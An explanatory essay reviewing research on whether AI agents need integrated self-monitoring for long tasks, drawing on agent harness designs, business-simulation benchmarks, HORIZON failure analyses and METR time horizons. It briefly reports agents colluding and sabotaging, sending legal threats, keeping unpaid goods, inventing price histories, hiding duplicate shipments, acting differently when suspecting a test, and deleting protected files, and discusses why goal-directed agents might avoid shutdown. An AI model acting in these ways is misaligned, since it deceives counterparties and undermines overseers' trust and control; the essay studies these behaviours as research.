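# Is integrated self-monitoring required for coherent long-horizon agency in AI systems?

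## What would it mean for self-monitoring to be required?

Self-monitoring in an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that the system tracks its own plans, progress, errors and confidence, and uses this information to choose what to do. Some researchers hold that an AI system can pursue an aim over thousands of steps only if one part of it keeps track of the whole in this way. Others point to systems that finish long projects by combining separate model calls, files and checking programs, even though no single part keeps track of the whole. The dispute is about safety as well as engineering, because a system with one part in charge of everything is more like the single-minded agent described in many warnings about AI than a loose collection of parts is.

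An agent is a system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and carries it out in pursuit of an aim. The agents in this dispute mostly run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text. A task is long-horizon if it needs many dependent steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes this from two things people often confuse with it: how much text a model can take in at once, and whether information persists from one step or session to the next. A model that can take in only a little text at once can still work through a task of ten thousand steps if software keeps summarising the earlier ones, and a model that can take in far more may still start every session with nothing from the last. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes a long-horizon task, which has one objective and ends with it, from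 a long-lived setting, such as a year of assistance to one user, which spans many objectives.

### How an agent is built and where its state sits

An agent's model is a large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary agents later calls do not change them. Facts and corrections that arrive after training go into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and are lost when the request ends, as Hernández-Lobato notes in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (2026). That paper proposes a design that would write such information into the weights during a session, and *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports experiments with a model that edits its own weights.

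Suppose a user asks a coding agent why a test fails. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on the working directory and the user's message. The model returns either an answer or a request for a tool, such as a command that prints a file. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where it continues until the model writes a message to the user, which can come after hundreds of tool calls.

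Each call starts with only the weights and the prompt. Codex sends the whole history every time, so that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Requests to Anthropic's standard interface for its Claude models are also expected to include the full history. Providers reuse earlier computation for an identical prefix, which saves time and money but adds no information. Codex preserves the model's reasoning from earlier calls only by sending it back, in encrypted form, in the prompt. The model has to recompute anything else it needs from the text.

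The prompt cannot grow forever, because a model's context window limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) one call can handle, input and output together. Osmani points out in *Long-running Agents* that even a million-token window fills up. Near the limit, Codex compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a much shorter list of items that represents it. The agent loses any details left out of that list unless something else has stored them, and nobody can say in advance which details a later step will need.

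Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a session log, a running record of every event, that sits outside both the context window and the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. In an earlier version, the log, the harness and the agent's workspace shared one container, so the session was lost when the container failed. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before," so without a log or notes, the agent starts over.

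Many systems run several agents at once, often on the same model. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* documents an arrangement in which a lead agent divides up the work and can assign tasks to copies of itself. The copies all use the same files, but each keeps its own conversation history. Because they share weights, they have the same general knowledge and habits, but one copy can't see what another has just read or decided. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes an extreme case, a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could share what it learned only through a code repository or a shared database.

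### When self-monitoring counts as integrated

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) defines metacognitive monitoring as tracking one's own reasoning, estimating the gaps in one's knowledge and using that estimate to regulate the run. The definition draws on the psychologists Nelson and Narens, who described a meta-level that watches an object-level and intervenes in it. A language model can watch without intervening, for example when it has a fairly accurate signal that its answer is doubtful but doesn't use that signal to pick an action. A loop that retries a failed command has a different weakness, because it repairs one step without changing the course of the whole run.

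Self-monitoring is integrated when it happens inside the system that makes the decisions and its output feeds directly into those decisions. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, built a small simulated agent that looks for food and avoids predators, and gave it both add-on and integrated monitoring. In the add-on version, signals such as confidence and surprise arrived as extra inputs that the agent could learn to ignore. In the integrated version, low confidence directly increased exploration, and predictions of the agent's own future state went into the part that selects actions. Xie also altered the monitor's output to see whether the agent's choice of action changed, a test that would suit other designs. If the choice does not change, the monitor has no part in the decision.

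An external check, which may be a test, a proof checker, a reviewer or a second agent, works from outside the agent that made the error and can have a lot of influence. Whether it counts as *self*-monitoring depends on what one includes in the self. Upreti and colleagues score monitoring from observable behaviour, whatever the system's internal design, and recommend symbolic verifiers as one way to improve it. A high score on their measure would therefore show that something regulates the run, but not whether that regulator is integrated.

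If we count the agents, the database and the checkers as one system, nearly every system that finishes a long project monitors itself, and the claim that self-monitoring is required becomes almost trivial. The claim is substantive only if it requires shared internal state, meaning one working memory inside the system that all of its decisions read from and write to. Files, databases, task lists and code repositories that carry information between calls or agents are an external record.

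In a language-model agent, the context window is the obvious candidate for shared internal state, but even the window is not clearly internal. Between calls, its history is stored outside the model, as a file of notes would be, and the harness has to send it back in. Every decision takes in the whole window, while a note affects only the decisions for which the agent opens the file. This is a difference of degree, so designs fall on a scale between internal and external state.

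The question of whether self-monitoring is required does not involve consciousness. Upreti and colleagues define monitoring by what it does, as does Xie, and neither infers any experience from it.

### From one context to many

| Design | What a decision takes in | What ties the work together | What can track the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with one long context | The full history of the task | The context window | The agent, at every step |
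| One agent that rereads its own notes | The current session and the notes it opens | Files and task lists | The agent, as far as its notes allow |
| A lead agent with helpers | For the lead, the plan and reports; for a helper, its own piece | Assignments and reports | The lead, mostly through summaries |
| Equal agents sharing a database | An agent's own piece and the entries it looks up | The database | No agent in particular |

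When an agent works in one long context, its plan and the actions that follow from it are in the same text. In Codex, the model uses a tool to update a task plan, and each update is added to the history included in later calls. The model therefore has the plan in its context for every decision, though it can still fail to act on it. Compaction already makes such an agent somewhat more like the note-keeping design.

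In an early Anthropic setup for long coding jobs, one agent split a specification into a task list, and a coding agent then built one feature at a time and left notes for the next session. Monitoring could be fully integrated within a session, but across sessions it was only as good as the notes. Anthropic later moved to a planner, a generator and an evaluator, which added an external check.

A lead agent with helpers is hard to classify. The lead has an overview, but much of it comes from reports, and the helpers, which make most of the detailed decisions, cannot read the lead's context. Anthropic's service also lets the lead write a program that runs other agents in phases and combines their results, so ordinary code handles part of the coordination without the lead's direct involvement. If such a team succeeds, that is evidence against the need for shared internal state. It is much weaker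 evidence against the need for an overview, because the lead had one.

Teams of equals are hard to find. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a setup that comes fairly close. Teammates have separate context windows, message one another and pick their next job from a shared list, though a lead still creates the tasks. The software blocks any task with unfinished prerequisites and uses file locks to prevent two agents from claiming the same task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, and struggle when they have to work with long-lived peers and no clear hierarchy. This could be a weakness of the models of mid-2026 or of leaderless teams in general, and the observation alone doesn't show which.

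### What "coherent" can mean

Chen and colleagues define coherence as consistency with "a single evolving representation of the goal" and of the plan. If "single" means one representation inside the agent, this definition nearly settles the question in advance, because a system without one would be incoherent whatever it achieved. It is safer to define task coherence by results, as keeping to an aim and maintaining an accurate picture of progress towards it over time.

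Joint coherence means that the outputs of separate parts fit together without contradiction. Dou and colleagues borrow the idea from software engineering that modules can each be correct while the larger system is wrong, because the modules rely on incompatible assumptions. For example, two agents might each write half of a booking system. Both have task coherence because they remember their assignments, report their progress accurately and finish. But they lack joint coherence if one stores dates with the day first and the other with the month first.

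An agent has preference coherence when its choices are free of the patterns that the coherence theorems of decision theory rule out. The simplest such pattern is a cycle. A travel-booking program might book every trip on time, with flights and hotels that match, and yet choose the cheap airline over the fast one, the fast one over the comfortable one, and the comfortable one over the cheap one. It has task and joint coherence, but its preferences expose it to a money pump, a series of trades that it would accept one by one but that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Conversely, an agent with no cycles in its preferences may always rank a finished data transfer above an unfinished one, yet start the transfer from scratch every morning because it has lost its notes.

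Evidence about one of these properties is therefore weak evidence about the others. When a team completes a proof, we know that its members kept to the task and that their outputs fit together, but we learn almost nothing about how the team would choose between options unrelated to mathematics.

### The capability claim and the pressure claim

People tend to conflate two claims when they ask whether integrated self-monitoring is required. One is the capability claim that systems without shared internal state fail at long tasks. This claim is mainly about task coherence and joint coherence, and experiments with existing agents can test it.

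The pressure claim holds that training, selection or redesign for coherence produces unified goal-directed agents over time, meaning systems whose parts all serve one stable set of goals across situations. Training could do this by changing the weights, and selection by keeping only the designs that work best. In redesign, engineers or agents could remove whatever makes the parts work toward different goals. Preference coherence matters most to this claim, because the usual argument is that a system with incoherent preferences wastes resources and so would gain from repairing them.

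Either claim could be true without the other. Separate agents might be able to finish long projects today, and further optimisation might still merge them into one. Or long tasks might require a single working memory, but with goals that last only as long as the task. For example, an agent that needs one continuous context to rewrite a program need not have any goals once the program runs.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, care about both claims because many arguments about dangerous AI assume a unified agent. In those arguments, a system with a stable goal almost always has reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. If long tasks require unity, or reliably lead to it, then commercial demand for agents that can work for weeks also pushes developers towards such systems. If neither is true, developers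 may be able to do the work with separate parts whose records people can read. Separate parts can still be unsafe. In experiments on groups of Claude agents, Anthropic found collusion and sabotage as well as coordination failures.

### How strong is "required"?

If integrated self-monitoring is logically necessary for long tasks, no possible system can do them without it, so a single counterexample would refute the claim, however slow or contrived. A program that makes a fresh model call for each of ten thousand steps and passes the result forward in a file already looks like one. A defender would have to reply that the file is internal to the system, which brings back the problem of where the system's boundary lies. To support the logical version, a theorem would have to show that the information must be held in one shared memory inside the system. A proof that memory must exist somewhere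 would not be enough, because the file would satisfy it.

Integrated self-monitoring is necessary in practice if no system that people can build with the available models, money and time can sustain coherent long-horizon agency without it. The ten-thousand-call program doesn't refute this claim if it is hopelessly unreliable. A counterexample would be a system without shared internal state that finishes tasks as long as those integrated systems finish, about as reliably and at a tolerable cost. A single success may not generalise. Formal proofs, for example, divide into separate statements, and a proof checker rejects every invalid step, but most kinds of work are harder to divide and check. Anyone assessing such a system also has to look for integration that its description leaves out, such as a researcher who steers the agents.

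Claims about practical necessity also need a date, because they can stop being true when models change. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so its engineers added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not show this behaviour in the same harness, and the resets served no purpose.

Integrated self-monitoring is helpful if systems do better with it than without it, other things being equal. Controlled comparisons are the right evidence for this claim. A lack of benefit across a wide range of tasks would refute it, while a null result in one environment would only narrow it. Keeping other things equal is difficult. A monitor adds parameters or computation, so a fair test needs a control with the same extra capacity but no monitoring. Xie included such a control. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how much of an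 agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness, so a comparison that changes both can easily credit the wrong one.

The pressure claim comes in the same strengths. In its logical form, anything with coherent preferences is already a unified agent, so one coherent system whose parts keep different goals would refute it. In its practical form, strong enough pressure reliably leads to unity. Systems that grew more coherent over many rounds of training or redesign while their parts stayed separate would be good evidence against this. In its weakest form, such pressure makes unity more likely. Refuting this would require following many systems under different amounts of pressure and finding that unity was no more common where the pressure was greater.

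## Why do single agents lose track of long tasks?

A small error rate is enough to ruin a long task. Suppose that an agent gets each step wrong with probability e, and that something catches and repairs a fraction d of these errors before they do any damage. Each step then leaves a lasting error with probability e(1 − d). If a single lasting error ruins the task, the agent completes all n steps with probability

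(1 − e(1 − d))^n

An agent that errs on 1% of steps (e = 0.01) completes a 500-step task about 0.7% of the time if nothing catches its errors. If something catches nine errors in ten (d = 0.9), it succeeds about 61% of the time. The task length it can complete half the time grows from about 69 steps to about 690.

An agent's performance depends only on e(1 − d), the rate of unrepaired errors per step, so it doesn't matter whether the agent notices its own mistakes or an external check finds them. An agent that errs once in a thousand steps and never checks its work does exactly as well as one that errs once in a hundred and repairs nine errors in ten. So when an agent finishes a long task, we can't infer that it monitors itself.

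*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the version of this formula without repair and draws a hopeful conclusion. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task an agent can manage, even though it looks like a minor gain on a test of short questions.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and that the chances of making a mistake and of catching it are the same at every step. It also assumes that the task can't be rescued once an error has slipped through. Real agents break these assumptions. The formula underestimates the chance of success for an agent that notices at step 300 that step 200 went wrong and goes back to fix it. It overestimates that chance if one mistake makes the next more likely, or if the agent keeps making a kind of error that the checker always misses, which can happen even with a checker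 that catches nine errors in ten on average. In a team, errors can also spread from one agent to another, which a formula for a single chain of steps leaves out.

### How one mistake leads to another

Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Because the prompt supplies the facts and the order of the steps, any failure must be a failure to carry out the plan.

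They first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without reasoning beforehand. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs with no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have stayed above half for 68 turns, so Qwen3-32B's accuracy per turn must have fallen.

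Models might do worse as a task goes on because the text in front of them gets longer, or because that text contains their own mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers filled the conversation history with earlier answers that had a chosen rate of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, but smaller models still did somewhat worse than at the start, so length does matter. The more errors the researchers inserted, the worse the models did, including the largest ones.

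The researchers call this self-conditioning. A likely explanation is that language models are trained to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of wrong answers will probably continue with another one.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Self-monitoring does not seem to explain this, because the models never referred back to their earlier answers in the reasoning that the researchers inspected. Non-reasoning models also improved when the researchers showed them only the most recent turns, which hid most of their old mistakes. Both remedies worked by weakening the influence of the model's earlier answers.

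Telling models to re-verify their previous total on each turn before continuing helped less. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks used up their context windows and their performance then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. A prompt instruction is only a crude form of self-monitoring, so this result does not count against designs that build the monitor into the agent's decisions. It does show that self-checks can use up context the agent needs to continue the task.

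Ignoring the past also solves only part of the problem. The experiment counts a turn as correct if the model updates the total correctly, even if the total it started from was wrong, so a model could score perfectly on later turns while carrying an early mistake to the end. Ignoring old errors keeps e from rising but does not improve d. It also suits this task unusually well because the running total is all a model needs from earlier turns, whereas an agent that forgets its last hour of debugging will repeat that work.

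Reasoning greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed on lists of more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120 steps, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result implies about one lasting error in 10,000 steps. These step counts are for 2025 models doing simple addition, and they do not transfer to work in which each step is harder or changes what the next step should be.

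To see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic settings, the researchers read annotated records of failed agents on three existing benchmarks. They judged that something similar happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on a benchmark of simulated household tasks. These figures are rough, since someone has to decide whether an agent repeated a mistake because it had made it before or because it lacked the knowledge to avoid it.

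A related problem is that coding agents can fail even after finding the right code. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 16,758 attempts by seven models to fix real software issues, and compared each attempt with a known correct solution. For the more capable models, in two of the three harnesses, 60–69% of failures came after the agent had found and edited the right functions.

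Kim and colleagues classified 914 such failures from one harness. In about 40% of them, the agent reached the correct code but later overwrote its own work or repeated itself without making progress, a pattern they call coherence collapse. In 29%, it edited the right file at least three times and none of the edits survived. In 11%, it wrote something close to the correct solution and then broke it. Five agents wrote exactly the reference solution and then destroyed it.

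When the researchers resubmitted those five lost solutions, all of them passed the tests, so saving a copy was enough to rescue the work without improving the model. But the researchers knew which copy to keep only because they had the answer. They also tried a version that did not need the answer, in which GPT-5 received feedback based on agreement among parallel attempts. Its success rate across 500 tasks rose by 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The agent, or something outside it, also has to recognise that the work is finished, which is harder than saving a copy.

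### Running a business for a simulated year

Business simulations test whether an agent can keep track of many loosely connected facts, such as what it has ordered, whom it owes and which suppliers have cheated it. Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published the first well-known one, Vending-Bench, in 2025. An agent ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Every model had some runs that failed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops from which they rarely recovered, and some sent legal threats.

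Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when an agent's run broke down and when its context window filled up, so a larger window probably would not have prevented most of the breakdowns. Other kinds of memory problems may still have contributed, because an agent can have a fact in its window and fail to use it.

The current version, Vending-Bench 2, gives a model $500 and one simulated year, and scores it by its bank balance at the end. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A run takes many millions of tokens. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol second at $14,428, ahead of Grok 4.7 at $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 at $9,235.

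Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, four times as much as the best model. It calculated that figure rather than measuring it from human players. Incoherence doesn't explain the whole gap, because a model can keep perfect records for a year and still negotiate badly.

新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in a year-long vending-machine benchmark after spending the year suspecting that it was in a test. It recalled details from the benchmark's published description, and it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices. Nothing in this account suggests that the model lost track of its business, and a model less alert to its own situation might have earned more.

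Willingness to cheat also affects the balance. In the September 2026 runs, Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Maintaining such a policy takes some consistency, so an agent can become more coherent without becoming safer.

Real shops are messier than simulated ones. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and people restock the machines for a fee. Anthropic's shop, Project Vend, began in 2025 with a single Claude agent in charge. The agent sold goods below cost, gave discounts to people who asked and lost money.

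For a second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent that set goals for the shopkeeper and ruled on its requests. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It had an overview and the authority to intervene, but it mostly shared the shopkeeper's tendency to please customers too readily. Anthropic suspected that the shop had begun to make money despite the manager. A fixed procedure that made the shopkeeper look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price appears to have helped more. Anthropic changed the models and tools at the same time, so the exact contribution of each change is unknown.

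Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models invent businesses and run them for real profit. Several of the businesses have lost money so far. One, which prints same-day funeral programmes, has made two sales and lost $503. Many human start-ups also lose money at first, so these losses are weak evidence about coherence.

### When an agent's notes help

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer look at what agents do with their own notes while running a simulated startup. The agent starts with $200,000 and eight employees, and has one simulated year to make money by accepting contracts. About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts one of their jobs, the work at least triples, and the agent almost certainly misses the deadline and pays a penalty. The simulation never identifies these clients, so the agent has to infer who they are from its own failures.

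The agent can see only its last 20 turns in a run that lasts hundreds. It also has a scratchpad, a page of notes that the harness inserts into every prompt. After 20 turns, the agent loses any information that it hasn't written there or looked up again. In the terms used earlier, the scratchpad is an external record, but it is an input to every decision, so the design comes close to a shared working memory.

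He et al. ran 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. Seven of the 12 models ended with less than they started with. They report that scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. In two-thirds of runs, the model never wrote down a client to avoid, while the three best models noted which clients were dishonest and took far fewer of their jobs.

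This is a correlation, and the study did not include runs without the scratchpad. Capable models may keep good notes and also run companies well for other reasons. The number of notes is a poor guide in any case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 4.6 notes per hundred turns to GLM-5's 2.7, and finished with an average of $103,000. What separated the models was whether the notes changed what they did next:

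- Gemini 3 Flash wrote about two notes per run and repeated the same cycle of four commands every turn. It accepted 12 jobs from dishonest clients and failed all of them, but got through enough honest work to end with $394,000.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out a correct rule on turn 7 of one run for whether its staff could meet a deadline, along with a rule to take one job at a time. On turn 8 it accepted four jobs without inspecting them. It later stopped updating its notes, which still recorded a balance of $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt.
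- Grok 4.20 noted correctly that it had a month of money left. With six days left, it accepted a job from a client whose jobs it had always failed.
- Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and mostly followed them, although in one run it took a job from a client on its own blacklist.

Grok's run shows monitoring without control. The agent's description of its situation was accurate and appeared in every prompt, but made no visible difference to which actions it chose. He et al. describe coherence as a pipeline in which an agent has to perceive a fact, record it, retrieve it and act on it, and they find that different models fail at different stages. The YC-Bench harness handles retrieval by inserting the notes, so most of the remaining failures are in recording or acting.

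Sonnet's case is less clear, because every agent had standing instructions to run several jobs at once when possible. Sonnet's own rule was better, but it may have followed the instructions instead. An agent that monitors itself well still needs some way to decide between what it has learned and what its user told it.

Keeping more history in the context window did not reliably help. The researchers gave four models the last 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns. Three of them did best with 30, and GPT-5.4 Mini more than doubled its final funds, but GPT-5.4 did best with 20. All four did worse when given more turns than their best setting. A single context that holds everything would be the simplest form of shared internal state, but these results suggest that adding history beyond some point made early-2026 models perform worse.

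### What goes wrong, and what monitoring could fix

A single benchmark can't show which kinds of failure are common. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by models from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, in a benchmark called HORIZON. The tasks involved websites, operating-system commands, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. The researchers started with tasks that agents could solve and lengthened them by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks together.

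Success rates held up for slightly longer tasks and then dropped sharply, at a different point in each domain. With the robot arms, GPT-5 models succeeded on 93% of the shortest tasks and 7% of the longest. Independent errors could hardly produce such a large drop. If each of the longest tasks had consisted of ten of the shortest, a 93% chance of success on each part would still have given the agent an almost 50% chance overall.

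The robot tasks also differed from the others because the agent wrote a complete plan before the simulator executed any of it. The agent could not notice if a cube slipped, so self-monitoring during the run could not have helped. The collapse is evidence that planning many steps ahead without feedback is hard.

Wang and colleagues sorted failures under seven labels, using a language model for most of the labelling. On a sample of 40 failures, the model's labels agreed closely with one human expert's (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Two experts agreed less well (κ = 0.61), so it is not always clear which label fits a failure. This section groups the seven labels into four kinds of failure.

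| Kind of failure | Example from HORIZON | What self-monitoring could do | What could help from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost memory | An agent compares a long list of contributors, and the first numbers drop out of its context window | Notice that something is missing, but not recover it | A file or database with the numbers in it |
| False belief about progress | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent carries on as if it had worked | Compare the expected result with the actual one | Software that stops the run when a command fails |
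| Bad planning | An agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data | Notice the danger before acting, or change a plan that isn't working | A planner or reviewer that approves risky steps |
| Drift from the goal | An agent told to leave sensitive system files alone later runs a script that deletes one | Compare each action with the original instructions | Permissions that make the deletion impossible |

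The strongest argument for self-monitoring is that agents form false beliefs about their own progress. In one run, an agent added a laundry detergent to a wish list, saw that it was there and went to look up an old order. It then decided that it still needed to add a detergent and started searching again. The agent needed an accurate record of what it had already done, not more information from the website or the instructions. A checklist that software ticked off would have met that need as well as self-monitoring.

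Drift is often a failure of attention. HORIZON labels many of these cases "catastrophic forgetting", including some where the instruction is still in the context window but the agent no longer acts on it. More storage won't fix those cases, because the agent has to be reminded of the instruction when it applies. The agent could do this itself by rereading its instructions, or a harness could repeat them.

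Lost memory, by contrast, gives little support to the idea that agents need a better monitor. An agent that knows it has forgotten a number is better off than one that makes the number up, but it still needs a record to consult. Planning failures give the idea more support than lost memory does, but only partial support. Self-monitoring can reveal that a plan is failing, but this helps only if the agent can still change course, which it may not be able to do if, for example, the backup is already gone.

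Wang and colleagues attribute 72.5% of failures to process-level risks, which are misread environments, misread instructions, bad plans and accumulated errors. The remaining 27.5% covers their two memory labels and false assumptions. Lost memory in the strict sense therefore accounts for less than 27.5% of failures, which fits the weak link between full context windows and breakdowns in Vending-Bench. They also report that planning and memory problems make up a larger share of failures as tasks get longer. They conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, but they tested models from 2025, and their prediction can be tested directly on later models.

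### How long a task agents can finish now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of progress on long tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an agent on every task several times and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

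GPT-5, from August 2025, has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR published new results in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's original analysis of March 2025. A 2025 model's failure to keep track of a shopping list may therefore not reflect what newer models can do.

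Measurements for the longest tasks are uncertain. On METR's older set of tasks, those above 16 hours were unreliable, which is one reason for the update. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of that set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time barely changed, so the trend is much more certain than any single model's horizon. In the title of METR's November report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

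A longer horizon partly means that agents are keeping better track, because METR excludes work that people could easily divide. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. But METR tests a model together with a harness, so its results don't show how much of the tracking the model itself does.

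Other things besides length also make a task hard. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If its failures came from random slips at a constant rate, most of these tasks would have had mixed results. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 30-minute tasks were barely more difficult for AI systems than two-minute tasks, although difficulty rose steadily with length after that. Many failures on long tasks must come from particular steps that the agent cannot do at all, where self-monitoring could at most prompt it to ask for help.

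Agents are still much weaker on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests from the November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A coding agent can run its program and see it crash, but an agent designing an evaluation has to find its errors using its own judgement. Poor self-monitoring or a lack of good ideas could explain the useless designs, and the results do not distinguish between the two.

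## Does monitoring help more when it is part of the agent's decisions?

In YC-Bench, Grok 4.20 monitored its finances accurately but did not act on what it found. Making an agent's choices depend on its monitor's output might fix this problem. Xie's experiment with a simulated forager tests this idea most directly, because it compares two ways of attaching the same monitoring modules to the same agent.

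### A small agent among predators

The agent lives on a ring 100 units long, with five sources of food and two predators. It gains 1 point for each item of food and loses 5 when a predator catches it. It can outrun the predators, but a danger zone sweeps round the ring at regular intervals. In a harder, changing version, the predators alternate between fast and slow phases, 30% of the food is poisonous but looks like the rest, and the agent's observations are noisy and incomplete. Self-monitoring, if it helps at all, should help in this version, because the agent has to notice when its expectations no longer hold.

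Xie gave the agent three monitoring modules:

- A metacognition module estimates the agent's confidence and divides attention between the fast, medium and slow parts of its network. It also measures surprise, meaning how far the network's internal state differs from the module's prediction.
- A self-model predicts the network's own internal state five steps ahead.
- A duration module estimates how much is happening and adjusts how heavily the agent discounts later rewards.

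The add-on agent can learn to ignore the modules' outputs. In the integrated agent, confidence determines how strongly training rewards exploration, the self-model's forecast helps determine which action the agent selects, and high surprise triggers the parts of the network to exchange information.

Xie trained each design from 20 random starting points. The table gives the average number of food items eaten per death over 50,000 steps, with the standard deviation across runs.

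| Design | Parameters | Changing world | Standard world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on monitoring | about 37,400 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 1.34 ± 0.82 |
| Integrated monitoring | about 38,400 | 1.08 ± 0.35 | 1.56 ± 0.90 |
| No monitoring | about 26,700 | 1.03 ± 0.32 | 1.38 ± 1.02 |
| Larger network, no monitoring | 38,649 | 1.18 ± 0.40 | 1.33 ± 0.94 |

The add-on modules failed because their outputs hardly varied. In one run that Xie examined closely, confidence stayed near 0.47, and surprise levelled off early and did not change when the agent died. The duration module changed the discount factor by 0.0002. When Xie shifted the confidence signal by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's action probabilities barely changed.

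Xie's explanation is that the modules compute their signals from the network's internal state, so the signals are a delayed and less detailed copy of information the network already has. Nothing in training penalises the agent for ignoring the signals. The modules did get better at predicting the network's state over training, so a module can learn to describe an agent well without affecting what the agent does.

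Integration raised the ratio in the changing world from 0.90 to 1.08. If the two designs were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time (p = 0.06). But the integrated agent did not clearly beat the agent with no monitoring, which scored 1.03 (p = 0.67). The add-on modules may have done some harm, perhaps because training pushed the network towards predicting itself instead of learning to find food. If so, integration mostly undid that harm, although the gap between the add-on agent and the unmonitored one could also be chance (p = 0.14).

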